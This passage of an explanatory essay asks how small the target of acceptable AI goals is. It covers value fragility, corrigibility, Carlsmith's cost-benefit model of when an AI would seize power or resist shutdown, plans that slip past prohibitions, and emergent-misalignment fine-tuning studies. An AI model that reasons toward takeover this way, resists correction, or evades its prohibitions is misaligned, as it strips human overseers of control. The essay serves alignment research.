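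The result assumes that the researchers sample from a continuous spread of states. If there is a single worst state and they could test exactly that one, they would exclude the fully catastrophic agents, but agents that bring about something almost as bad could still pass.

### What would rule out the worst cases

A stronger kind of test would exclude such spikes. Suppose the agent's value for every state, without exception, is within $\varepsilon$ of the human value. Let $x_f$ be the state people like best and $x_g$ the one the agent likes best. Then

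$$f(x_g) \ge g(x_g)-\varepsilon \ge g(x_f)-\varepsilon \ge f(x_f)-2\varepsilon$$

The agent's favourite state is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. At the junction, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent would value the crash at no more than 0.1 and letting both trains go straight at no less than 0.8. So value isn't fragile if we measure the distance between two value functions by their largest disagreement on any state.

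The authors accept that a bound like this excludes the worst cases, but they doubt that anyone could enforce it because the largest disagreement depends on the whole function. A change in one tiny region can alter it drastically. Researchers who test samples can learn that large errors are rare among the states they sample from, but not that there are none. This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone. It doesn't show that large errors are present, and someone with other reasons to think the learned function was smooth would have less to worry about.

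A proxy reward that is close to the true reward at every step can still lead to the wrong behavior if the agent maximizes its average reward over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal earns a large reward $M$ but commits the agent to a very long stretch in an ordinary state. Another state is useful only as a means to the goal. Suppose the proxy matches the true reward except that it gives $M/20$ for each step in that state. If the long stretch lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns an average of about $M/1{,}000$ per step, while staying in the means state earns $M/20$ under the proxy, about 50 times as much, so the agent stays there and never reaches the goal. The proxy's error is only a twentieth of the largest reward, but it is much larger than the average reward from pursuing the goal.

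### Existence and likelihood

These theorems prove that catastrophic goals exist, including some that pass strict tests of certain kinds. They don't show how common these goals are or whether training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say they have shown of such goals "only that they exist" in their continuous case. They call the function with the thin spike unnatural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They would need a goal prior to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and they argue that assuming training favours simple functions doesn't settle the matter.

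There can be catastrophic goals within any distance of the right one, however small, without almost all nearby goals being catastrophic. Similarly, there is a fraction between any two different numbers, but if you pick a number between 0 and 1 evenly at random, the probability that it is a fraction is zero. The theorems don't show whether catastrophic goals near the right one are rare, like fractions, or common, so they don't establish that the target is small.

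If an AI will be powerful enough to find and bring about whatever state it ranks highest, evidence that it agrees with people almost all the time isn't enough to show that it is safe. We would also need evidence about the kinds of errors that training produces.

### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, questioned the fragility argument in a 2019 essay, "But exactly how complex and fragile?" She notes that the usual examples involve a person writing down a description of a good future and forgetting something like consciousness, much as someone describing a face might forget the nostrils. But developers can train a machine learning system on examples instead of writing the description by hand. A system trained on many faces learns imperfectly what a face looks like, but what it produces usually looks very much like a face. She expects values learned this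 way to be slightly wrong too, but much less likely to destroy everything of worth than values that someone tried to write down.

One reply is that a learned model can do well on typical cases and still give its highest scores to bizarre ones. When researchers simply search for the image that makes a network respond most strongly, they tend to get noise and strange patterns rather than a recognisable object. These images resemble the spikes in the proof, and an AI that searches for the state of the world that best satisfies its learned values would be doing the same kind of search. A defender of Grace's view can say that image networks trained only on labelled pictures represent the objects poorly, that richer data would fix more of these errors, and that a system that keeps learning can correct its mistakes as they come up. Neither side's prediction about learned functions follows from the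 theorems.

Grace also points out that the world is already full of agents whose values differ from those of humanity as a whole. Most people differ a little, some differ a lot, and companies and political processes also diverge. Laws and social pressure keep much of this in check. She doesn't find it obvious that imperfectly aligned AI would be worse. One sceptic said that his best friend's values differ slightly from his own, but that it would probably be a pretty good outcome if his friend became superintelligent.

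This creates a dilemma for defenders of fragility. If any small difference in values is ruinous under strong optimization, then a future optimized for one person's values would be nearly worthless to almost everyone else, and the problem isn't specific to AI. If the differences between people are tolerable, then some slightly wrong values are good enough, and the question is whether an AI's errors would be tolerable too. Yudkowsky's picture of a few critical values suggests they might not be, because nearly everyone has sympathy, boredom and consciousness, while an AI might not. That is a reasonable answer, but anyone who accepts it has to give up the claim that being slightly wrong is enough for disaster. The friend example is also limited, since nobody has ever seen what a person would do with the power to reshape everything.

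Finally, Grace argues that much of the pessimism depends on an AI taking over suddenly and keeping its values forever. If people can keep correcting and replacing AIs, the outcome depends on how quickly they do so compared with how quickly AIs gain influence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly show that a person who updates the robot's proxy as the world changes can benefit from its work even though each proxy is incomplete.

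### Fragile compared with what

Some people who replied to Grace thought the dispute was badly posed, because "slightly wrong" means nothing until someone says how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Two goals that seem close in human concepts may be far apart in a network's representation of the world, or the reverse. The railway agent is close to the right values if we count its errors, but about as far from them as possible if we measure its largest error. One commenter argued that value is clearly fragile under many mathematically simple measures, and that nobody knows which measure is relevant. Others answered that machine learning is good at learning measures of similarity that nobody could write down. It is harder to check whether it learns the measure people use, especially in situations unlike the training data.

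Other participants stressed that fragility also depends on what happens after the values are in place. They ask how much worse the outcome gets when an agent's motives change by a certain amount, given how the agent acts and what others can do about it. The same flawed goal can be harmless in a system with little influence and disastrous in one that searches all possible outcomes for its favourite. Near misses could therefore do much less harm if AIs were designed not to push any goal to its limit. For the same reason, two people who agree about an AI's values can still disagree about whether those values are in the target.

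## How the target grows or shrinks with the AI's role

How much a flawed goal matters also depends on the job people give the AI, so each kind of job has its own target.

The most demanding role for an AI is to optimize the future without correction, and Yudkowsky calls an AI built for this a sovereign. It has to want exactly what people would want after ideal reflection, because it won't let anyone stop it if it turns out to want something else.

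A second kind of AI follows instructions and accepts correction, even when that means letting people shut it down or change its values. Researchers call such an AI corrigible, though Yudkowsky sometimes uses the word for any powerful AI that has imperfect values but doesn't take over.

A third kind of AI refuses to seize power, whatever else it wants. People are mostly like this. Carlsmith (2025) points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that people don't share each other's values perfectly and would resist being killed or brainwashed, but they aren't trying to wipe out humanity. An AI like this might ignore instructions or resist shutdown, so it could be a bad product without causing a catastrophe.

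These targets don't nest inside each other. A sovereign with perfect values would hit the first target but miss the other two, because it would do its job by taking control of the world. An AI that cares nothing for art or friendship would miss the first target but might hit both of the others.

### When seizing power is worth it

In an earlier essay in the same series, Carlsmith analyses when an AI would choose to seek power against its developers' wishes. The analysis covers AIs that make plans and care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from hacking into more computers. An AI that does have time compares its best plan for seizing power with its best alternative, and four factors decide the matter:

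- Satisfaction is how good the best alternative is by the AI's standards.
- Ambition is how much it values the power it would get if the plan succeeded.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- Failure aversion is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and spend the rest of her life on the run. If $p$ is the chance of success, a simple way to write her choice is that she steals when

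$$p(A-I)-(1-p)F > S$$

where $A$, $I$, $F$ and $S$ are her ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and satisfaction. Suppose these are 10, 2, 6 and 3 on some scale. With even odds the left side is 1, so she keeps her job. If success were certain it would be 8, and she would steal. Her values are the same in both cases.

This means that developers can make an AI safer by changing its options as well as its motives, and that the set of acceptable goals is larger when seizing power is difficult or unrewarding. Developers can also make the AI more satisfied with what it already has. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many unintended motives may take few resources to satisfy. If an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, developers can give it the score, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously.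 An AI has less reason to fight people over a flawed goal that they can easily satisfy.

### What fragility does before and after a takeover

In informal notes from 2024, Carlsmith used a version of this framework to separate two roles that value fragility plays in arguments about AI risk. The first concerns what an AI does with the world after taking it over. If fragility holds and the AI's values are slightly wrong, the result is probably close to worthless for people. The second concerns whether the AI tries to take over at all, and there fragility's role depends on how easy a takeover would be.

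If an AI could take over in a great many ways with almost no risk, failure aversion would barely affect its choice. Inhibition would matter little too, because the AI could look for a route that involves nothing it objects to. The choice would then depend mainly on whether $A$ is greater than $S$, even slightly. An AI that would get 99% of what it wants from a world run by humans might still take over for the last 1%. This applies even to an AI with excellent values, unless those values include a robust objection to taking control as such. Fragility is therefore needed to predict that people would regret an easy takeover, but not to predict the takeover itself.

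When takeover is hard, fragility also affects the AI's decision. An AI that wanted paperclips would get very few from a universe devoted to human flourishing, just as people wouldn't want a universe full of paperclips. If people use advanced AI to optimize the future for their own values, an AI with slightly different values may see that future as nearly worthless, which makes its satisfaction low.

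How much an AI values a human-run future can greatly change the chance of success it needs to justify attempting a takeover. Ignoring inhibition, suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed attempt is worth zero. If the AI values the human-run future at 99, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%, but if it values that future at 2, a chance just over 2% is enough.

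Carlsmith lists several things that could weaken this conflict. People might share power among many groups and never push any set of values to its limit. The AI might care mostly about the near future, or it might need help from many other AIs and have to split the gains with them. People could also make credible commitments to leave AIs something they want. Each of these would make the human-run future look better to the AI or the takeover look worse, so some slightly wrong goals that would otherwise be unacceptable would count as acceptable.

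### Rejecting options without sharing aims

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that current training methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives, and that the future these AIs most prefer will contain nothing people value. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He grants that optimizing very hard for long-term aims that aren't exactly right leads to a roughly worthless world. He expects human training data to give AIs some human-like concepts, but he still thinks current methods will probably not get the aims exactly right. However, he argues that developers don't need to get them exactly right, and should aim instead for AIs that follow instructions safely. He thinks such AIs can have much stranger motives without disaster.

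His reason is that safety of this kind depends mainly on motives that apply to actions, whereas a sovereign's safety depends on the outcomes it aims for. Someone who refuses to lie, for example, considers whether what she is about to say is a lie, and she may refuse to say it even if that will lead her to tell five lies later. An instruction-following AI would likewise consider whether each action follows the instructions. It would shut down if told to, even though it could then follow no further instructions.

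Some AIs will still have to work toward distant outcomes, such as the growth of a company over several years. Carlsmith wants them to do this only because their instructions call for it, and to stop when the instructions change.

To show how much error this allows, he imagines two AIs that behave honestly in training. One is motivated by the human concept of honesty, and the other by "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty keeps the first AI from deceiving people to gain power, schmonesty may well do the same for the second. The two concepts need to agree only in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Two honest people would also disagree about some strange hypothetical cases, but that alone isn't a reason to expect either to commit fraud.

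He thinks that rejecting dangerous actions is more like labelling photographs of cats than like producing the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make some errors that no person would make, but they can still label new photographs reliably. Producing the most cat-like image is a harder test, because the search favours images that the classifier wrongly rates as cat-like. A prohibition works as a filter, so the AI checks that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds. Even if it did look for the most "schmonest" action available, meaning the one that best fits its imperfect concept of honesty, that action might be odd, but there is no particular reason for it to involve taking over the world.

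Carlsmith says that people have offered some arguments for the fragility of value, but he hasn't seen similar ones for what he calls the fragility of corrigibility. This is the claim that decision rules that differ slightly, but produce identical behaviour in training, will probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking on new inputs. He also thinks the reasonably good behaviour of AI systems in unfamiliar situations up to late 2025 counts against the claim. This is a fair challenge to anyone who infers from an AI's strange motives that it will take over. But a lack of arguments for fragility is only weak evidence that small differences in decision rules are safe, and those systems had few opportunities to seize much power.

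### Routes around a prohibition

The comparison with labelling photographs is weakest when an AI is pursuing a long-term goal and a prohibition gets in the way. Photographs aren't chosen for their ability to get past the classifier, but an AI searching for the best plan will tend to find whichever plans its prohibitions fail to exclude. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. If a prohibition catches all but one in a million of the harmful plans, and there are a billion such plans, about a thousand get through. Even errors this rare are dangerous, because a powerful optimizer will tend to find them, just as it will tend to find a thin spike in a value function.

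Carlsmith considers this one of the two biggest problems for his approach. He adds that it would arise even for an AI with perfectly human ideals of honesty and duty, since the AI could look for a takeover plan that violates none of them. The problem is less severe if developers can limit the number of routes to takeover, as they might with AIs that aren't yet far more capable than people.

The other big problem is how much weight to give the prohibitions. If the weight is too low, a large enough prize will outweigh them. If it is too high, the AI may be so cautious about breaking a rule that it is useless. Carlsmith doubts that absolute prohibitions are a good idea, so developers have to find a weight between these extremes.

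A deeper objection is that accepting correction conflicts with having goals at all. An AI that tries to earn money over ten years has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it will earn nothing while switched off. Yudkowsky has argued that a powerful AI will act as if it were maximizing one consistent set of preferences, because an agent that doesn't can be exploited. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the item it started with and less money.

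Carlsmith replies that an agent's preferences can be consistent at every moment even if the standard it applies changes from one moment to the next, as it does for someone who cares about not lying *now*. He also thinks that being exploitable in theory may do too little harm to matter, since charisma and energy seem to help people succeed much more than immunity to exploitation does. But he takes seriously the plainer worry that intelligent, self-aware minds may strongly tend to pursue their own ends, and that making them permanently obedient would mean fighting that tendency. He has no decisive answer, and the conflict gets worse the more people want AIs to pursue ambitious long-term goals.

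Carlsmith also concedes that alien motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. If we know that an AI is applying the human concept of honesty, we can guess what it will do in a case nobody has tested, but we can't if it is applying schmonesty. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike its training because it would have more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no dangerous options, then test and train it at that fixed level before giving it more freedom. That plan requires developers to know which options would be dangerous to give an AI that may be smarter than they are. It still seems extremely dangerous to him to rely on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power if they have strange drives, and he hopes that less capable AIs can help people find an alternative.

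### A small weight on human survival

The target would be much larger if people could survive even after an AI took over. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them, because it could use the energy in living things and in the sun, and because people might build a rival superintelligence. He thinks making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, at least if the caring has to last as the AI grows more capable and reflects on its values.

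The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for doing so would be enough. He guesses that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone, mostly because keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month. Human societies spend more than a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on many things they barely care about. Christiano expects AI preferences to be messy enough that some small concern for people is quite likely. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%, and thinks those who say 99% are wrong.

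Soares agrees that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doubts that this would save existing humans. People preserving a wilderness might also decide to end the suffering of the animals in it, which would change it beyond recognition. An AI might similarly replace us with a version of humanity that it liked better. In a related exchange, Christiano answered that someone who tries to help other creatures and learns that they hate the help will normally try something else. The main question is whether a small concern would be for what actual people want or for the AI's own idea of people.

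Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one for which more resources are always better. Christiano reasons similarly that such an AI will probably have at least one drive that favours people. If each of 100 independent drives has a 1% chance of being of some particular kind, the chance that at least one of them is that kind is about 63%. The same calculation applies to kindness, greed and a dislike of humans. But drives produced by a single training process may not be independent, and nobody knows the real probabilities.

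A small weight on human survival would also prevent only some deaths. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* agrees that keeping people alive would probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. It concludes that a very small motive could save many people from the side effects of industrial expansion, but probably not from other dangers. Christiano's list of these dangers includes wars between AIs, threats that weaker AIs carry out during a takeover, and preferences that conflict with human survival. Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that people would fight back, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

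If Christiano is right, far more goals would let people survive than would make an AI a good sovereign. People would still lose control of the future under many of these extra goals. Christiano says he cares a lot about whether humanity builds a flourishing civilisation, as well as whether people die, and Soares cares mainly about what happens to the rest of the universe. An AI that left people alive on a small reserve would hit the survival target but miss the one that matters most to either of them.

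| Case | What it requires of the AI | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizes the future without correction | Long-term aims that are exactly right, or nearly so | Value fragility applies in full; even a good sovereign takes control from people |
| Follows instructions and accepts correction | Motives that reject dangerous actions in the situations it actually meets | Routes that its prohibitions miss; conflict with long-term goals; strange motives are hard to predict |
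| Refuses to seize power, whatever else it wants | An aversion to taking control that outweighs its ambition | Unblocked routes; the aversion may be too weak if takeover is easy; it may still resist shutdown |
| Takes power but lets people survive | A small weight on the survival of actual people | The weight may attach to a replacement; people may die in the takeover; they lose control of the future |

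## Dimensions and the shrinking of volume

An AI's goals usually have to meet several requirements at once. A safe assistant, for example, has to be honest, respect other people's property and stop when told to. Each new requirement can only shrink the target, and if the requirements are independent, the target shrinks very fast.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky argues that goals can vary in far more ways than beliefs. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects it, so capable AIs should end up with roughly the same picture of the world. He thinks nothing comparable narrows down an AI's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), because its "degrees of freedom" are unbounded. Each independent degree of freedom is a dimension of goal space.

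### Why the volume shrinks

Suppose a goal has $d$ components, such as how much weight it gives to honesty, and each can take any value within some range. A goal is acceptable if every component falls in an interval that covers a fraction $t$ of its range. The target volume is then

$$t^d$$

If $t$ is 0.9, each requirement is easy to meet on its own. But five of them leave 59% of the space acceptable, and 100 leave about 0.003%. For half the space to be acceptable with 100 components, each interval would have to cover 99.3% of its range.

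A test that limits the total error can be much stricter. Picture a cube with sides of length 1 and the ideal goal at its centre. The largest ball that fits inside contains every goal within a distance of 0.5 from the ideal. It fills this share of the cube:

$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. When $d$ is even, $\Gamma(d/2+1)$ is just the factorial of $d/2$.

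| Components | Every component within 90% of its range | Ball inside the cube |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 79% |
| 5 | 59% | 16% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.25% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.0000025% |
| 100 | 0.003% | about 2 in $10^{70}$ |

The ball's share of the cube collapses because small errors on many components add up to a large distance. For a random point in the cube, the squared distance from the centre averages $d/12$. With three components, the typical distance is 0.5, the same as the ball's radius. With 20 components it is about 1.3, so almost every point is outside the ball, even though no component is more than 0.5 from its ideal value.

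### Why spread matters more than the number of coordinates

A tailor could take 100 measurements of every customer, but a shop can fit most people with a modest number of sizes, because tall people mostly have long arms and legs too, and some measurements hardly differ from one person to the next. Goals might likewise have many features that vary together or hardly vary at all. The small-target argument therefore depends on the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which goals vary enough to matter.

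Suppose a goal has 100 independent components and is acceptable if each is within 0.5 of its ideal value. Suppose also that the goal prior gives each component a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the ideal. If every standard deviation is 1, each component has a 38% chance of being close enough. The chance that all 100 are is

$$0.383^{100} \approx 2 \times 10^{-42}$$

Now suppose 95 of the components have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other five stay at 1. A narrow component misses only if it lands more than five standard deviations from its centre, so all 95 pass more than 99.99% of the time. The chance that the five wide ones also pass is $0.383^5$, so the overall chance is about 0.8%. The goal still has 100 coordinates and the target has the same size and shape, but training is about $4 \times 10^{39}$ times as likely to hit it as when every component had a standard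 deviation of 1.

This is the mathematical core of the reply that training does not draw evenly from goal space. But concentration in the wrong place does harm, as it did in the toy case with 1,000 goals. If the centre of one of the 95 narrow components shifts by 1, that component is acceptable only if it lands at least five standard deviations from its new centre, on one particular side. The chance of that is about 3 in 10 million, so the overall chance of an acceptable goal falls from 0.8% to about 2 in a billion.

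Shifting a wide component by the same amount does much less harm, since its own chance only falls from 38% to 24%. When a component's centre is 1 away from the ideal, no spread gives it a chance much above 24%, and a spread much narrower than 1 gives it a lower chance.

### Measuring effective dimension

Measures of effective dimension usually start from a covariance matrix, a table of how much each component varies and how much each pair of components varies together. The matrix determines a set of uncorrelated directions, and its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, are the variances along them.

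One common summary of them is the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) traces to a 1970 paper by Bell and Dean:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and $d$ if it is spread equally over all $d$ directions, and it changes smoothly in between. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) gives the example of $n$ equal eigenvalues with the rest at zero, which makes the ratio exactly $n$. Making one of the $n$ a little smaller lowers the ratio to between $n-1$ and $n$.

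For the 100 components with equal spread, the participation ratio is 100. In the uneven case, the variances are 1 for five components and 0.01 for the other 95, so

$$PR = \frac{(5 \times 1 + 95 \times 0.01)^2}{5 \times 1^2 + 95 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{5.95^2}{5.0095} \approx 7.1$$

The answer is a little above five because the narrow components still contribute some variance. Other measures give these components more weight. One is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares of the total variance, treated as probabilities. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that this number is never smaller than the participation ratio. For the uneven case it is about 12.4.

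Neither number can simply replace $d$ in the volume formula. The participation ratio doesn't depend on where the distribution is centred, so shifting a narrow component leaves it at 7.1 even though the chance of an acceptable goal falls by a factor of millions. It also doesn't depend on how close to the ideal a goal has to be. If every component had to be within 0.05 of the ideal instead of 0.5, the 95 narrow components would no longer almost always pass, and the overall chance would be about 2.5 in $10^{47}$. The relevant effective dimension depends on how widely goals are spread compared with the errors people can tolerate.

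### Requirements that move together or make up for each other

Multiplying the separate chances gives the right answer only if the components are independent. Suppose all 100 components have a standard deviation of 1 but are perfectly correlated. If one is acceptable, they all are, so the overall chance is 38%.

A general result covers the cases in between. *Royen's proof of the Gaussian correlation inequality* (2015) explains Thomas Royen's proof that, for a normal distribution centred on zero, the chance of landing in both of two symmetric convex sets is at least the product of the separate chances. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Šidák's lemma, an earlier version for intervals, is enough for this example. *Discrepancy Theory* (2026) uses the lemma to reduce a probability in many dimensions to one-dimensional probabilities. So if the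 goal prior is normal and centred on the target, correlations between components can make the probability of hitting the target higher than the product estimate, but never lower.

But they may not raise it enough to help much. If every pair of the 100 components has a correlation of 0.9, the chance that all are acceptable is about 3 in 10 million, which is far better than 2 in $10^{42}$ but still tiny. The participation ratio of these components is only 1.2, so by that measure they have barely more than one dimension. But each component still varies on its own with a standard deviation of about 0.32, and with 100 of them, at least one will almost always fall outside the acceptable range.

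Correlation can also reduce the share of AIs that meet every requirement, if the required traits are negatively correlated. Suppose developers want an AI to be above average both in following instructions and in refusing harmful ones. If the two traits are independent and normally distributed, a quarter of AIs will qualify. If they have a correlation of −0.8, only about 10% will. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to requirements that are symmetric about the centre, and "above average" is one-sided.

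The formula $t^d$ also treats every failure as fatal. Suppose again that each of 100 independent requirements has a 90% chance of being met. The chance of meeting all of them is 0.003%, but if an AI has to meet only 80, the chance is 99.9%. Having many requirements then makes a good result more likely, because the number of failures is nearly always close to ten. The threshold matters, since the chance of meeting at least 95 is only about 6%.

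Real values may involve a few essential requirements and many inessential ones. If three are essential, as Yudkowsky suggests of sympathy, boredom and consciousness, and an AI can fail a fair number of the others without much harm, the overall chance of success is about $0.9^3$, or 73%. A dispute about whether the target is tiny can therefore come down to how many requirements are essential. That number depends partly on the AI's role, because people can tolerate more flaws in an AI they can correct.

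### What the components of value might be

All of these calculations assume a list of components, but there is no agreed list for goals. The number of weights in a network can't be used as the number of components, because many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Psychologists who study human values at least have lists that they have tested on large numbers of people.

In *Basic Human Values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes ten values that he thinks people in all cultures recognise: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Researchers measure these values by asking people how important various things are to them, or how much they resemble a person with certain aims. Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle, with similar ones next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite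 sides. For instance, pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others.

He finds that two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs from self-interest to concern for others, and the other from openness to change to a preference for order and tradition. Evidence for this structure comes from samples in 67 nations. Researchers in 18 countries also added values they thought the survey might have missed, but these fitted into the existing ten.

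But the number ten is partly the researchers' choice. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divide the same circle into 19 values and find support for the division among 6,059 people in ten countries. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain why people's answers to different questions go together. They describe the values as a continuum and say that researchers can work with 19, ten, four or two, depending on their purpose. The count also depends on what researchers are comparing. *Schwartz Value Theory* summarises individuals' values with two conflicts but compares whole societies on three dimensions.

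If an AI had to be within 90% of the range on every component, the target volume would depend heavily on which list of components we chose.

| Way of dividing up human values | Components | Target volume |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's two dimensions | 2 | 81% |
| Four broad groups | 4 | 66% |
| Original basic values | 10 | 35% |
| Refined values | 19 | 14% |
| Individual items in the longer version of Schwartz's survey | 57 | 0.2% |

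The smaller figures are probably too low. When one value is split into several closely related ones, they tend to vary together, so they shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent. Splitting one acceptable goal into ten variants and counting each separately is the same mistake. Listing values in more detail doesn't by itself make the target harder to hit.

It would also be a mistake to take two or ten as the effective dimension of AI goals. Factor analysis works on the differences between people, so it misses what they have in common, such as the concern for consciousness that nearly everyone has. Most of Schwartz's respondents rate most values as mildly to very important, and they disagree about priorities among aims they largely share. An AI could have aims that aren't on Schwartz's list.

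The causes of variation also differ between people and AIs. Schwartz attributes much of the variation between people to their circumstances. For example, parents with young children avoid risks, and people who become frailer with age care more about security. An AI has no children and doesn't age, although it may learn from human writing that certain values tend to go together. AIs could therefore vary along fewer directions than people do, or along different ones.

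One experiment suggests how the structure can change. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, including each person's answers to 21 questions about values. The models then answered 15 questions about attitudes as if they were each person. Across the 12,442 people for whom all the answers were available, the participation ratio (at most 15) was 9.67 for the real respondents, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini.

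Suchecki and Florès rescaled every question to have the same variance before calculating the ratio, so their figures measure how strongly answers to different questions correlate, not how widely the answers to each question vary. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six of the 15 questions. Suchecki and Florès suggest that the models rely on the same few values for many questions, which would make their answers correlate. Some of the gap may also come from people answering carelessly or changing their minds, because random variation weakens correlations and so raises the human figure.

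The models' mean answers were also off-centre, differing from the human mean by an average of 0.44 standard deviations per question for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Interest in politics is the clearest example. About 20% of the real people said they were not at all interested, but the models almost never gave that answer. GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" 89% of the time, compared with 33% for people. Its answers had 13% of the human variance, and their mean was 0.64 human standard deviations above the human mean. This resembles the narrow component with a shifted centre, though here the shift is small enough that many answers are still close to the human average.

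The study is weak evidence about AIs' goals, since a model playing 14,000 different people need not share any of their goals. It also compares roles played by one model, not separately trained models. It does show that when a system trained on human writing imitates human attitudes, the imitated attitudes can have about half as many effective dimensions as the real ones, and a different centre.

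## Whether character traits vary independently in language models

The small-target argument relies on multiplying many small chances to get a tiny one, which is valid only if an AI's traits can go wrong separately. Training might instead push the traits all the same way, which would leave developers with far fewer things to get right but also fewer independent safeguards. Researchers can test this by training a model to change one trait and checking whether the others change too.

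### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes it praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

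Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. The replies in the first contained secure code. The replies in the second contained the same insecure code as before, but users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request matters because it explains the assistant's behaviour without assuming bad intentions.

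Training on the second control's educational data can still produce misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on this data seven times with different random seeds. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and got almost no misaligned answers. But when they put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. GPT-4o models trained on the educational data reached only 0.3% with the note, so the effect varies between models.

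Training a model on bad advice produces broad misalignment at least as effectively as training it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains besides code, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. Training on incorrect answers in a single domain produced broad misalignment, while training on correct ones didn't. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

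Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, which carries much less information than thousands of written examples. They take this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

Replications have found the effect in some models and not others. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduces it in GPT-4o but cites earlier work that did not find it in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, after training on insecure code. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), alignment scores fell after insecure-code training in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two Qwen models much larger than Qwen3-32B.

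### Finding a direction and testing it

Training a model to write bad code may also change its answers about money because the same internal change causes both. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across that list. If one direction controls many kinds of bad behaviour, training that moves a model's activations along it will change all of them.

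*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a standard recipe for finding such a direction:

1. Collect 50 prompts, each with one misaligned response and one aligned response.
2. For each response, average the activations at a chosen layer over all the words of the answer.
3. For each prompt, subtract the aligned average from the misaligned one.
4. Average these 50 differences and rescale the result to length 1.

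If $m_i$ and $a_i$ are the averages for prompt $i$, the direction $u$ is

$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}(m_i - a_i), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

This finds whatever distinguishes the two sets of responses, including differences in subject or style that have nothing to do with misalignment. Researchers therefore test the direction by changing the activations $h$ while the model is writing. They can add the direction at some strength $\alpha$, or remove whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

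$$h_{\text{added}} = h + \alpha u, \qquad h_{\text{removed}} = h - (h\cdot u)\,u$$

For a model with only two activations, $h=(3,4)$, and a direction $u=(1,0)$, adding the direction at strength 2 gives $(5,4)$ and removing it gives $(0,4)$, so only the first number changes. If adding a direction makes an ordinary model give misaligned answers, and removing it stops a misaligned model from giving them, then the direction helps cause those answers.

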